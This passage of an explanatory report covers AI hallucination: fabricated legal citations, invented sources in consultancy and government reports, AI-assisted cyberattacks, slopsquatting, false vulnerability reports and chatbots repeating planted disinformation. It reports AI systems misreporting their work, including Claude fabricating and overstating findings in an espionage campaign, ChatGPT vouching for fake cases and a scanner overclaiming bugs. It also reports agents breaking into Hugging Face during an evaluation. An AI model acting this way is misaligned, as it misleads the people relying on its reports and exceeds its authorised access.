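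Models also overstate other people's research. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their scientific source texts. Most models tended to generalize too far, for example by turning "the treatment was effective in this study" into "the treatment is effective". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, even when told to be accurate. In a separate comparison, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalization were nearly five times higher for models than for human writers. Every fact in such a summary may appear in the source, so a reader can find the error only by noticing that a qualification is missing.

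### Why a cheap, strict check matters

The same model can be very useful in one field and a burden in another, even if it is equally reliable in both, because the cost of checking its work can differ. Suppose that 10% of attempts at a problem succeed, each attempt costs $50, and a check always identifies the correct ones. If each check costs $10, a correct result costs $600 on average, because it takes ten attempts and ten checks. If each check is an expert review that costs $2,000, a correct result costs $20,500.

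The check also has to be strict. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are correct and $f$ the share of wrong results that the check lets through. If the check passes every correct result, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + p}$$

If 10% of an AI system's attempts are correct, and a check accepts all of those and 1% of the wrong ones, about 8% of accepted results are wrong. If the check accepts 20% of the wrong ones, that share rises to 64%. Making more attempts does not lower the share, because it adds wrong and correct results in the same proportion.

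For a correctly stated theorem, Lean keeps $f$ close to zero. A model can try thousands of proofs, and the failures use up only computing time. The score in Epoch's test was easy to compute but not strict, since an agent could raise it by repeating runs until it got lucky. Researchers could make it stricter by fixing the number of runs in advance and testing the final method on fresh ones. Checking in part of empirical research can therefore become more like checking in mathematics. Programs can already rerun code and trace some numbers to their sources.

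Judging a conclusion is harder to automate. The three Kosmos reports contributed an average of 34 statements each, of which about seven were wrong. Nothing in the text marked which ones, so a scientist relying on a report would have to check every statement. That may still be worthwhile, since Kosmos's academic collaborators estimated that a full run did about six months of their own work. But that estimate covers only the time needed to produce the findings, and time spent verifying them reduces the saving.

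## Records of failures in courts, companies and governments

Some AI-generated errors reach a court, a client or the public before anyone checks them. People who track these incidents can describe what went wrong in each case and who bore the consequences. Courts provide the best records because judges explain their decisions in writing, while a company can quietly correct an invented source in its own report.

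### How the court database is compiled

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the most widely cited list of court cases involving AI-generated falsehoods. He started it in spring 2025, after noticing while teaching that little data existed on the problem. He finds cases through targeted searches and tips from readers, and uses software to extract and tag the details. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), a profile in the ABA Journal.

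Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. Most entries concern invented citations, and others concern false quotations or misrepresentations of real cases. Entries range from a warning over one citation to a suspension over dozens.

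### Mata v. Avianca

The first widely known case began as a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. The passenger's lawyers in New York used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that do not exist. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT said it was. When the airline's lawyers and the judge could not find the decisions, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

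On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He wrote in his ruling that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks (2026), *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He penalized the lawyers both for the original error and for their conduct after it came to light. Charlotin lists a few earlier cases, including one in which an electoral court fined a Brazilian lawyer in April 2023 over a filing co-written with ChatGPT.

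### Rapid growth and an apparent fall

NPR (2025) reported that Charlotin had found 206 cases by July 2025. By mid-May 2026, he had found 1,455. According to Fortune (2026), such cases appeared two or three times a month before he started collecting them, and about five times a day a year later. Some of this growth must come from better searching, since more people send in cases as his database becomes better known.

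The quarterly number of cases has fallen during 2026, however. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better AI models and tools.

Delays in finding cases could explain part of the fourth-quarter drop. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but it had only 117 from the fourth quarter. If both totals are up to date, at least 33 of the additions were older cases, and the figures for earlier quarters are still rising. But at the rate of 117 cases in the first 54 days, the full quarter would have about 200, little more than half the third-quarter figure. Delays would have to be long to explain the whole drop.

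The errors may also be getting harder to spot. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed that they are now often false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If models now invent fewer cases but misquote more real ones, the number of recorded errors could fall faster than the actual number.

Neither the growth nor the fall measures how reliable the models are. If lawyers used AI for ten times as many filings and the share of those filings with an invented case fell by 80%, the number of filings with an invented case would still double. Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found, but he told Robert that there aren't that many, "all things considered". Both can be true, because courts handle a huge number of filings and most errors in them never lead to a written decision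 about AI.

### Countries and parties

On 10 October 2026 the database had 2,184 cases from dozens of countries, of which 1,492 (68%) were American. Charlotin says his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there, so the American share is a poor guide to where the problem is worst.

Counts for a single country can also differ because people define the problem differently. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker of British cases reached 100 in October 2026, including both suspected and confirmed cases (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026 alone, but the Bureau counted undisclosed AI use as well as false output. In one of its cases, a police officer had Microsoft's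 Copilot draft a victim's statement and asked for a version that would make a judge weep.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, tallied the American entries from the database file in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 entries (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI, so these counts don't show that lawyers are more careful. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

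### The usual consequences

Most lawyers in the database did not lose their licence or pay a large sum. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found that 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. These figures mix fines with orders to pay the other side's legal fees, which can be much higher. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and required a three-hour course on using AI, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits.

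Penalties tend to be heavier for lawyers who hide the problem or repeat it. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In June another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined each $2,500. It noted that an early admission and apology might have led to a lighter penalty. In Alabama, a lawyer promised a court not to repeat the mistake, then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

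Ohio's Supreme Court went further in November 2026 and indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she had also neglected clients and represented them incompetently, so her suspension is not evidence of the usual penalty for AI errors.

### Cases where nobody can prove that AI was used

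Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 466 list the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". In some entries, the evidence that AI was used is weak. In an Australian entry from May 2023, a man representing himself cited authorities that did not exist, and the court said only that he might have had help, "perhaps" from a program such as ChatGPT. People misremembered and miscopied citations long before chatbots, so a few entries may not involve AI.

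A lawyer's denial also doesn't establish that AI wasn't used. In *Prososki v. Regan*, decided by the Nebraska Supreme Court in March 2026, a lawyer appealing a divorce decree had filed a brief full of false authorities. He denied using AI and blamed careless copying from a legal database, a cracked laptop screen and filing the wrong draft. The court found that these explanations could not account for cases and quotations that did not exist, but it didn't decide whether AI had produced them. It struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline. Vaquill, citing local television reports, writes that the lawyer admitted in an affidavit the following month that he had used AI, and that the chief justice suspended him.

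The court listed problems with 20 cases, statutes and court rules cited in the brief, of which only four were fictitious. The other 16 were real, but the brief miscited them, made up quotations from them or credited them with holdings they did not contain.

### Deloitte, KPMG and a White House report

Outside the courts, finding such errors depends on a reader who happens to know the subject. In 2025 the Australian government published a report for which it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000. The report examined the computer system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a nonexistent book by a colleague. The report also attributed an invented quotation to a federal judge. In October 2025 Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used a system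 running GPT-4o for part of the work. Deloitte also repaid the last instalment of its fee.

Deloitte delivered the report without confirming its references, and the department published it without noticing the errors, so at least two checks failed. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but a client pays for such a report partly so that it can rely on the evidence without repeating the research. Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations made on such a basis.

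KPMG's errors lasted longer. In October 2025 the firm published a report on how businesses use AI agents to serve customers. In June 2026 GPTZero, whose software conferences use to screen references, examined the report's 45 citations and found that only five pointed accurately to real sources. According to the passage of GPTZero's findings quoted by Going Concern, an accounting news site, 28 of the other 40 referred to a real source with a reworded title or invented details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to identify. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* described all 40 titles as fake, which makes the sources sound more fictitious than they were.

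The false case studies were more serious. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* says KPMG made false claims about AI use at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. The Financial Times confirmed the errors, and all four organizations disputed KPMG's claims about them. GPTZero suspected careless use of AI search. If so, the model may have misdescribed real pages, and someone at KPMG could have caught the errors by opening the links or contacting the organizations.

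GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, so outside confirmation matters. It also found fake footnotes and citations in four reports by PwC Middle East. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, lists this case in its public monitor of AI incidents as *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026). The monitor's summaries of this case and the KPMG one are labeled as AI-generated. They are useful for finding incidents, but the original investigations are better sources for details.

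Government documents can also contain made-up references. In May 2025 a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on childhood chronic disease, with more than 500 references. Reporters at the news site NOTUS checked them and found that seven of the cited studies did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she had not written a paper that the report attributed to her. The White House called the errors "formatting issues" and replaced the references.

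Officials didn't say whether the commission had used AI. The Washington Post found that some of the report's links contained a marker typical of OpenAI's software. This is good evidence that AI helped compile the references, but not that it drafted the conclusions. The president had given the commission 100 days. The reporters' check of the references needed no medical expertise, and the commission could have done it before publication.

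### Who is responsible

Courts have consistently held the person who signs a filing responsible for it. The Nebraska court held that lawyers have the same duties of honesty, competence and diligence whether or not they use AI. It also agreed with courts elsewhere that a lawyer can "knowingly" make a false statement by consciously avoiding the truth or failing to check a brief. Clients can also suffer for their lawyer's error, and here the court dismissed the client's appeal after checking the original judgment for obvious error and finding none.

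Lawyers who use a specialized product still have a duty to check its output. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a research tool from the company behind Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, warned that errors remain a risk even with tools from trusted legal technology companies, which is consistent with tests of such tools. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, law firm managers are responsible for setting clear policies on AI, and the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task.

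Courts disagree about whether new rules would help. The Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers certify how they had used AI but decided against it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes a 2026 change to court rules that requires filers to verify that their cited authorities exist and are accurately cited. Such a rule mostly repeats an existing duty, but it may help people without a lawyer, who are less likely to know about that duty.

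A business can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement travel. The airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information, but the tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The conversation took place in November 2022, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model, but the tribunal's reasoning would also apply to one that did.

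Claims against developers have had mixed results. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, had quickly established that the claim was false, and had never published it. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent or that Walters had suffered any loss. A case in which a reader believed such a claim and acted on it would be harder to decide.

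Four months later, a court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had posted a false statement on X about a campaign group's funding. The order barred xAI from repeating the claim but awarded no damages. Grok had posted the statement publicly from its own account, whereas ChatGPT had given its answer to one sceptical user.

A Chinese ruling reported in January 2026 concerned a chatbot that had given a user wrong information about a university and then promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the developer, because a program cannot make a legal commitment on its own. It also treated the chatbot as a service instead of a product, so the user had to prove that the developer was at fault. The court dismissed the claim because the developer had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps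 to reduce them. Under that standard, a developer does not have to guarantee that its model's answers are true, and a user who relies on a false one will usually bear the loss.

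## Evidence from cybercrime

Attackers who use a language model to break into computer systems also rely on its answers, and a false answer can waste their time or expose them. Hallucination could therefore protect potential victims. The evidence suggests that it slows attackers down, but less than it once did.

### An espionage campaign with invented results

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using the company's model Claude to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

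According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The attackers may not have spent long checking Claude's work. In Anthropic's two examples, Claude worked for one to six hours, and a person then spent two to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. But these reviews may not include all the checking, and Anthropic gives no error rate. Some security specialists were sceptical of Anthropic's account, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

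### Threat reports from 2026

A year later, some attackers appeared to need less human help. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) in November with the subtitle "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one AI system in Google's findings attacked known software flaws without human input. Fixes already existed, so the victims must have been slow to install them. Google also found state-backed groups and criminals adopting teams of AI agents, according to *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026).

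Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop's summary, the report concludes that state-sponsored hackers have lost the skill advantage they once had over lone criminals. One case in the report is a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations.

*Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026), however, reports a different view from the same month as Google's report. Selena Larson of the security company Proofpoint argued that relying on AI had led attackers to make many mistakes, and that there was little evidence they had become more sophisticated. Both accounts can be right, because a few capable groups can automate their attacks while many others use AI badly.

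By 17 November 2026, the public list *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) included 289 reported attacks in which someone had stated or credibly suspected the use of AI. The AI only assisted a person in 197 of them, worked partly by itself in 67, and ran on its own in 25. Partly or fully autonomous cases rose from 13 of 80 in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026.

These figures cover only attacks that people noticed and wrote up. For 201 of the 289 attacks, the list has only one independent publisher, often a company with something to sell. A developer's report of an attack that used its own model also advertises the model's abilities and the developer's skill at catching misuse, and security firms benefit when their customers are worried.

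A developer also sees only its own users. Anthropic suggested that other leading models probably behave as Claude did in the espionage campaign, but it had no data on them. A separate Anthropic analysis covered 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse, so it left out everyone the company failed to catch. Attackers who run an open model on their own machines leave no record with any developer.

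Threat reports can't show how often hallucination makes an attack fail, because the cases they miss could bias the count either way. Careless attackers are easier to catch, so the reports may exaggerate how often AI leads attackers into mistakes. But when a false result stops an attack early, the intended victim may never notice, and nobody reports it.

### What GPT-6 Astra can do

Controlled tests can measure how often a model succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) classifies Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. This means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

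In several of these tests, the model must prove it broke in by retrieving a secret code, called a flag, that it could not otherwise reach. In one internal test of this kind, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, compared with one for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra look for unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. It produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public one. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It also broke the protections of an operating system within 12 hours. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but gave the model no ideas.

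The outside evidence is more mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra did not break into any fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The evidence that it can defeat the best-protected systems therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI suspects that past exposure to such flaws inflated the score. In one case, the model recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

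The system card doesn't report how many false findings Astra produced before it succeeded, so it may still invent results often. The tests show that such errors no longer prevent a model from completing difficult attacks when it can test its own ideas. Astra's public version has safeguards meant to prevent such use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

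### Why attackers can tolerate more errors

An attempted intrusion usually shows at once whether it worked. If a model invents a password, the login fails and the attacker can try something else. This is the same advantage that cheap, strict checking gives mathematicians who use Lean. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

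$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that is wrong 95% of the time would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may keep repeating the same mistake, so this figure overstates the benefit of retrying, but retrying does help. In Irregular's tests of long attacks, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average and solved nine of the ten challenges at least once. Sol averaged 27% and solved six.

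Defenders have to judge every security alert, and nothing immediately shows them when they are wrong. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related security alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that only 5.8% of them were genuine risks. The article links the rise to companies' own adoption of AI, so the alerts are not a count of attacks. The figures may not apply to companies in general.

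Suppose a defender with 1,000 such alerts uses an AI tool that correctly judges 95% of the genuine risks and 95% of the false alarms. The tool would pass on about 55 genuine risks along with 47 false alarms, and dismiss about three genuine risks. The false alarms waste some time, but the dismissed risks are worse because nobody will look at them again unless they cause visible damage.

The attacker's advantage has limits. A failed attempt can alert the target, and in Irregular's shorter exercises Astra averaged 100% at finding and exploiting flaws but only 52% at evasion. Some results are also hard for an attacker to check. An attacker can test a password by trying it, but a spy who receives an invented summary of stolen files may believe it. This doesn't hinder people who spread false news, since they don't need true statements. Defenders searching their own software can also use strict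 checks, because triggering a flaw proves it is real.

### Invented package names

Attackers can also exploit hallucination. Programmers install packages (ready-made pieces of code) from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. Trying to install it usually fails, but if an attacker has registered the name, the programmer may install malicious code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack "slopsquatting".

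For *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and checked whether the software packages they named existed. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models and collected 199,840 responses. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. The rate for the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was far below the earlier average for open models, but the lowest rate among the five was practically the same as the lowest from 2024. The five included smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and none could look up package names, so an agent that searches the registry may do better.

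These rates depend on how carefully the packages are checked. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper used old package lists and counted some correct code as wrong because a package's name in code can differ from its name in the registry. Correcting such errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

All five models invented the same 104 names, which suggests that they learned some mistakes from similar training text. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov accidentally left a list of such names public for six months, then compared them with similar unpublished names. Publication had no detectable effect on registrations, but the comparison was too small to detect an increase unless registrations rose to about one name in ten.

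Few people seem to register the package names that models invent. Of 2,282 such names, 25 had been registered about six months later. At least one of those packages contained malware, while some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to keep the names out of use. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov counted registrations, not installations, so the study doesn't show how many programmers were harmed.

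Checking that a package exists before installing it guards against invented names only until somebody registers them. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) used 300 prompts to test coding models that run on a user's own computer, and 76% of the runs contained no invented package. Half of the names they flagged were already in the registry, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. An existence check would have accepted all of these, although a lookalike isn't necessarily malicious.

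### False vulnerability reports

Other false output wastes defenders' time even when nobody intends an attack. The project that maintains curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has documented this unusually openly. Phones, cars and televisions all contain curl, so a serious flaw could affect many people. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws.

Language models made it easy to submit convincing reports of software flaws that did not exist. *Daniel's week* (2024), by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, reported that about 7% of submissions to the project in December 2024 were obvious "AI slop". His *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) put the share at about 20% by July 2025, when only about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine. Each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours. If three people each spend an hour on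 every report and one in 20 is genuine, the team spends 60 person-hours for each real vulnerability.

AI may not explain the whole decline from earlier years, when more than 15% of reports were genuine. About three quarters of the 2025 reports were neither genuine nor obvious slop. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the people who sent those too, but he couldn't prove it. LWN reports that he asked people to declare their use of AI, banned offenders and shamed them in public. None of this worked well enough, and the project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

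The reports then improved quickly. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. The share of genuine vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Ending the rewards probably discouraged some careless reporters. But maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, so better AI tools are probably part of the explanation.

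Better reports created a different burden, because maintainers have to fix real flaws as well as read the reports. By May the curl project was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that they took up almost all his working time. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the 87 from almost seven years of paid reports. In October it began to handle minor vulnerabilities in public so that more people could help. Stenberg acknowledged in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

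The remaining errors are now mostly overclaiming. In November 2026, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Genuine vulnerability | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases but exaggerated the importance of most of them. The project had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so fewer findings qualified. The fix proposed in the completely wrong report would have introduced the flaw it warned about. That September, the same service had helped an Anthropic researcher find one of curl's worst flaws in years, so the maintainers could not safely ignore its reports. When Stenberg described the 45 findings,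 11 of the bugs still needed fixing, and he was considering whether the project should stay in the programme.

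## Evidence on false news and disinformation

Someone who reads a false news story, unlike an attacker who tries an invented password, may never find out that it is wrong, and the person spreading it may not care. Language models can misreport the news by accident, repeat falsehoods planted online, and help people argue for false claims. Audits of chatbots' answers cover the first two problems, while the evidence on persuasion comes from randomized experiments.

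### News questions from real audiences

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of how AI assistants report the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. These were questions audiences had asked, such as how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether they added their own slant.

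The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. A BBC/EBU toolkit defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user, so the figure is not a hallucination rate. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, some of which gave no source. Significant accuracy problems, including outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants combined.

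Radio France, for example, asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini presented a crude joke from a satirical programme as fact, added words to the quotation, and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of this. Answers about simple, stable facts had far fewer problems. Excluding sourcing issues, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the earthquake's death toll.

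The broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use their own material where possible. Few ordinary users do that, and it gave the assistants an extra way to fail. Broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for audiences, so they are not neutral judges. However, they did report that, on the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in tests in May and June 2025.

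The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those results are a poor guide to current rates because newer models have since replaced the assistants tested. Meanwhile, in the Reuters Institute's yearly survey, the share of people who use chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026.

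Chatbots still make errors about breaking news. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported that Grok had mistaken a clip of a fire near Glasgow Central Station for footage of an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said the same clip showed a residential fire in Tel Aviv in 2024.

Publishers can also spread AI fabrications. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a summer supplement whose writer had used AI. It recommended ten books that do not exist and quoted experts whom reporters could not trace, including a supposed food anthropologist at Cornell University. A site that publishes AI-written articles without an editor is even less likely to notice an invented expert. This single case does not show how common invented experts are.

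### Falsehoods planted for models to find

Retrieval lets a chatbot answer questions about recent events, but it also exposes the chatbot to whatever anyone publishes. In an early test in June 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gave ten chatbots 57 prompts about stories created by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive spreading misinformation from Moscow. The chatbots repeated Russian disinformation, according to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024).

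NewsGuard regularly audits the leading chatbots on false claims that are circulating online. It tests each claim with a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request to write something that spreads it. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

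Much of the apparent doubling came from the chatbots answering questions they would once have declined, as the share of prompts they declined fell from 31% to zero over the same year. Among the prompts they did answer, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, so the chatbots did get worse by this measure. If all the answers that were not false corrected the claim, corrections rose too, from 51% to 65%. Closed-book tests show the same trade-off when a model stops abstaining.

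NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. This may not be an improvement, since the claims change between audits. The results for individual chatbots are even less reliable, because each chatbot gets only 30 prompts, three for each of ten claims. The Decoder reports a rate of 10% for Claude in August 2025, which would be three responses out of 30. That is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to about 27%.

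Failure rates also vary by language. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reports rates above 50% for Russian and Chinese, two of the seven languages NewsGuard tested in 2025. These rates count refusals to answer as failures, so they overstate how often the chatbots repeated a falsehood.

Some of the false claims come from networks of websites. The best known is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages and have few human readers. In a more recent case, when NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, Copilot cited AmigoNews, which put the number at 8 million and is part of a network of 13 fake news sites that a French government watchdog had uncovered. Chatbots also draw on openly state-run media. Reporters Without Borders found them serving content from sanctioned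 Russian outlets, as reported in Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

It is hard to know whether the publishers were targeting chatbots. A site with thousands of articles and hardly any readers could be meant for AI models to pick up, but it could also be meant to influence search rankings or supply links for social media. A citation shows that the chatbot picked up the site's content, whatever the publishers intended.

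Planting false narratives seems to work best when nobody has published a correction. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers tested models on false narratives with little credible coverage. The models rejected 93% of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may choose narratives that are easier to refute, so their articles might not explain the whole difference.

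### How often a user would meet a planted falsehood

NewsGuard chooses claims that it knows to be false and words some of its prompts to elicit them, so its rates are weak evidence of what an ordinary user sees. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a gentler test. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives pushed by Russia, China or Iran and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, but did not ask the chatbots to write propaganda. Six popular chatbots with web access debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time.

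The chatbots also did better than search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the narrative at all in 12 of 180 responses (7%), while 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%) offered nothing relevant except the falsehood. The standard for search pages was generous, since a page passed if one relevant link did not repeat the false claim. AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than the ordinary links below them, and Bing's summaries failed most of the time.

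Roughly a fifth of the answers were muddled, neither clear successes nor clear failures. For instance, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI said it could not confirm the numbers, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

Google objected that even these questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The objection seems right about everyday exposure. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis in which about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If one in 100 of those concerned a planted falsehood, and the chatbot repeated it 28% of the time, about 160 in every million conversations would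 pass one on. The one-in-100 figure is a guess, though, and none of these audits measured it. The objection applies less to the broadcasters' study, because its questions came from real audiences.

### Whether persuasive models are less accurate

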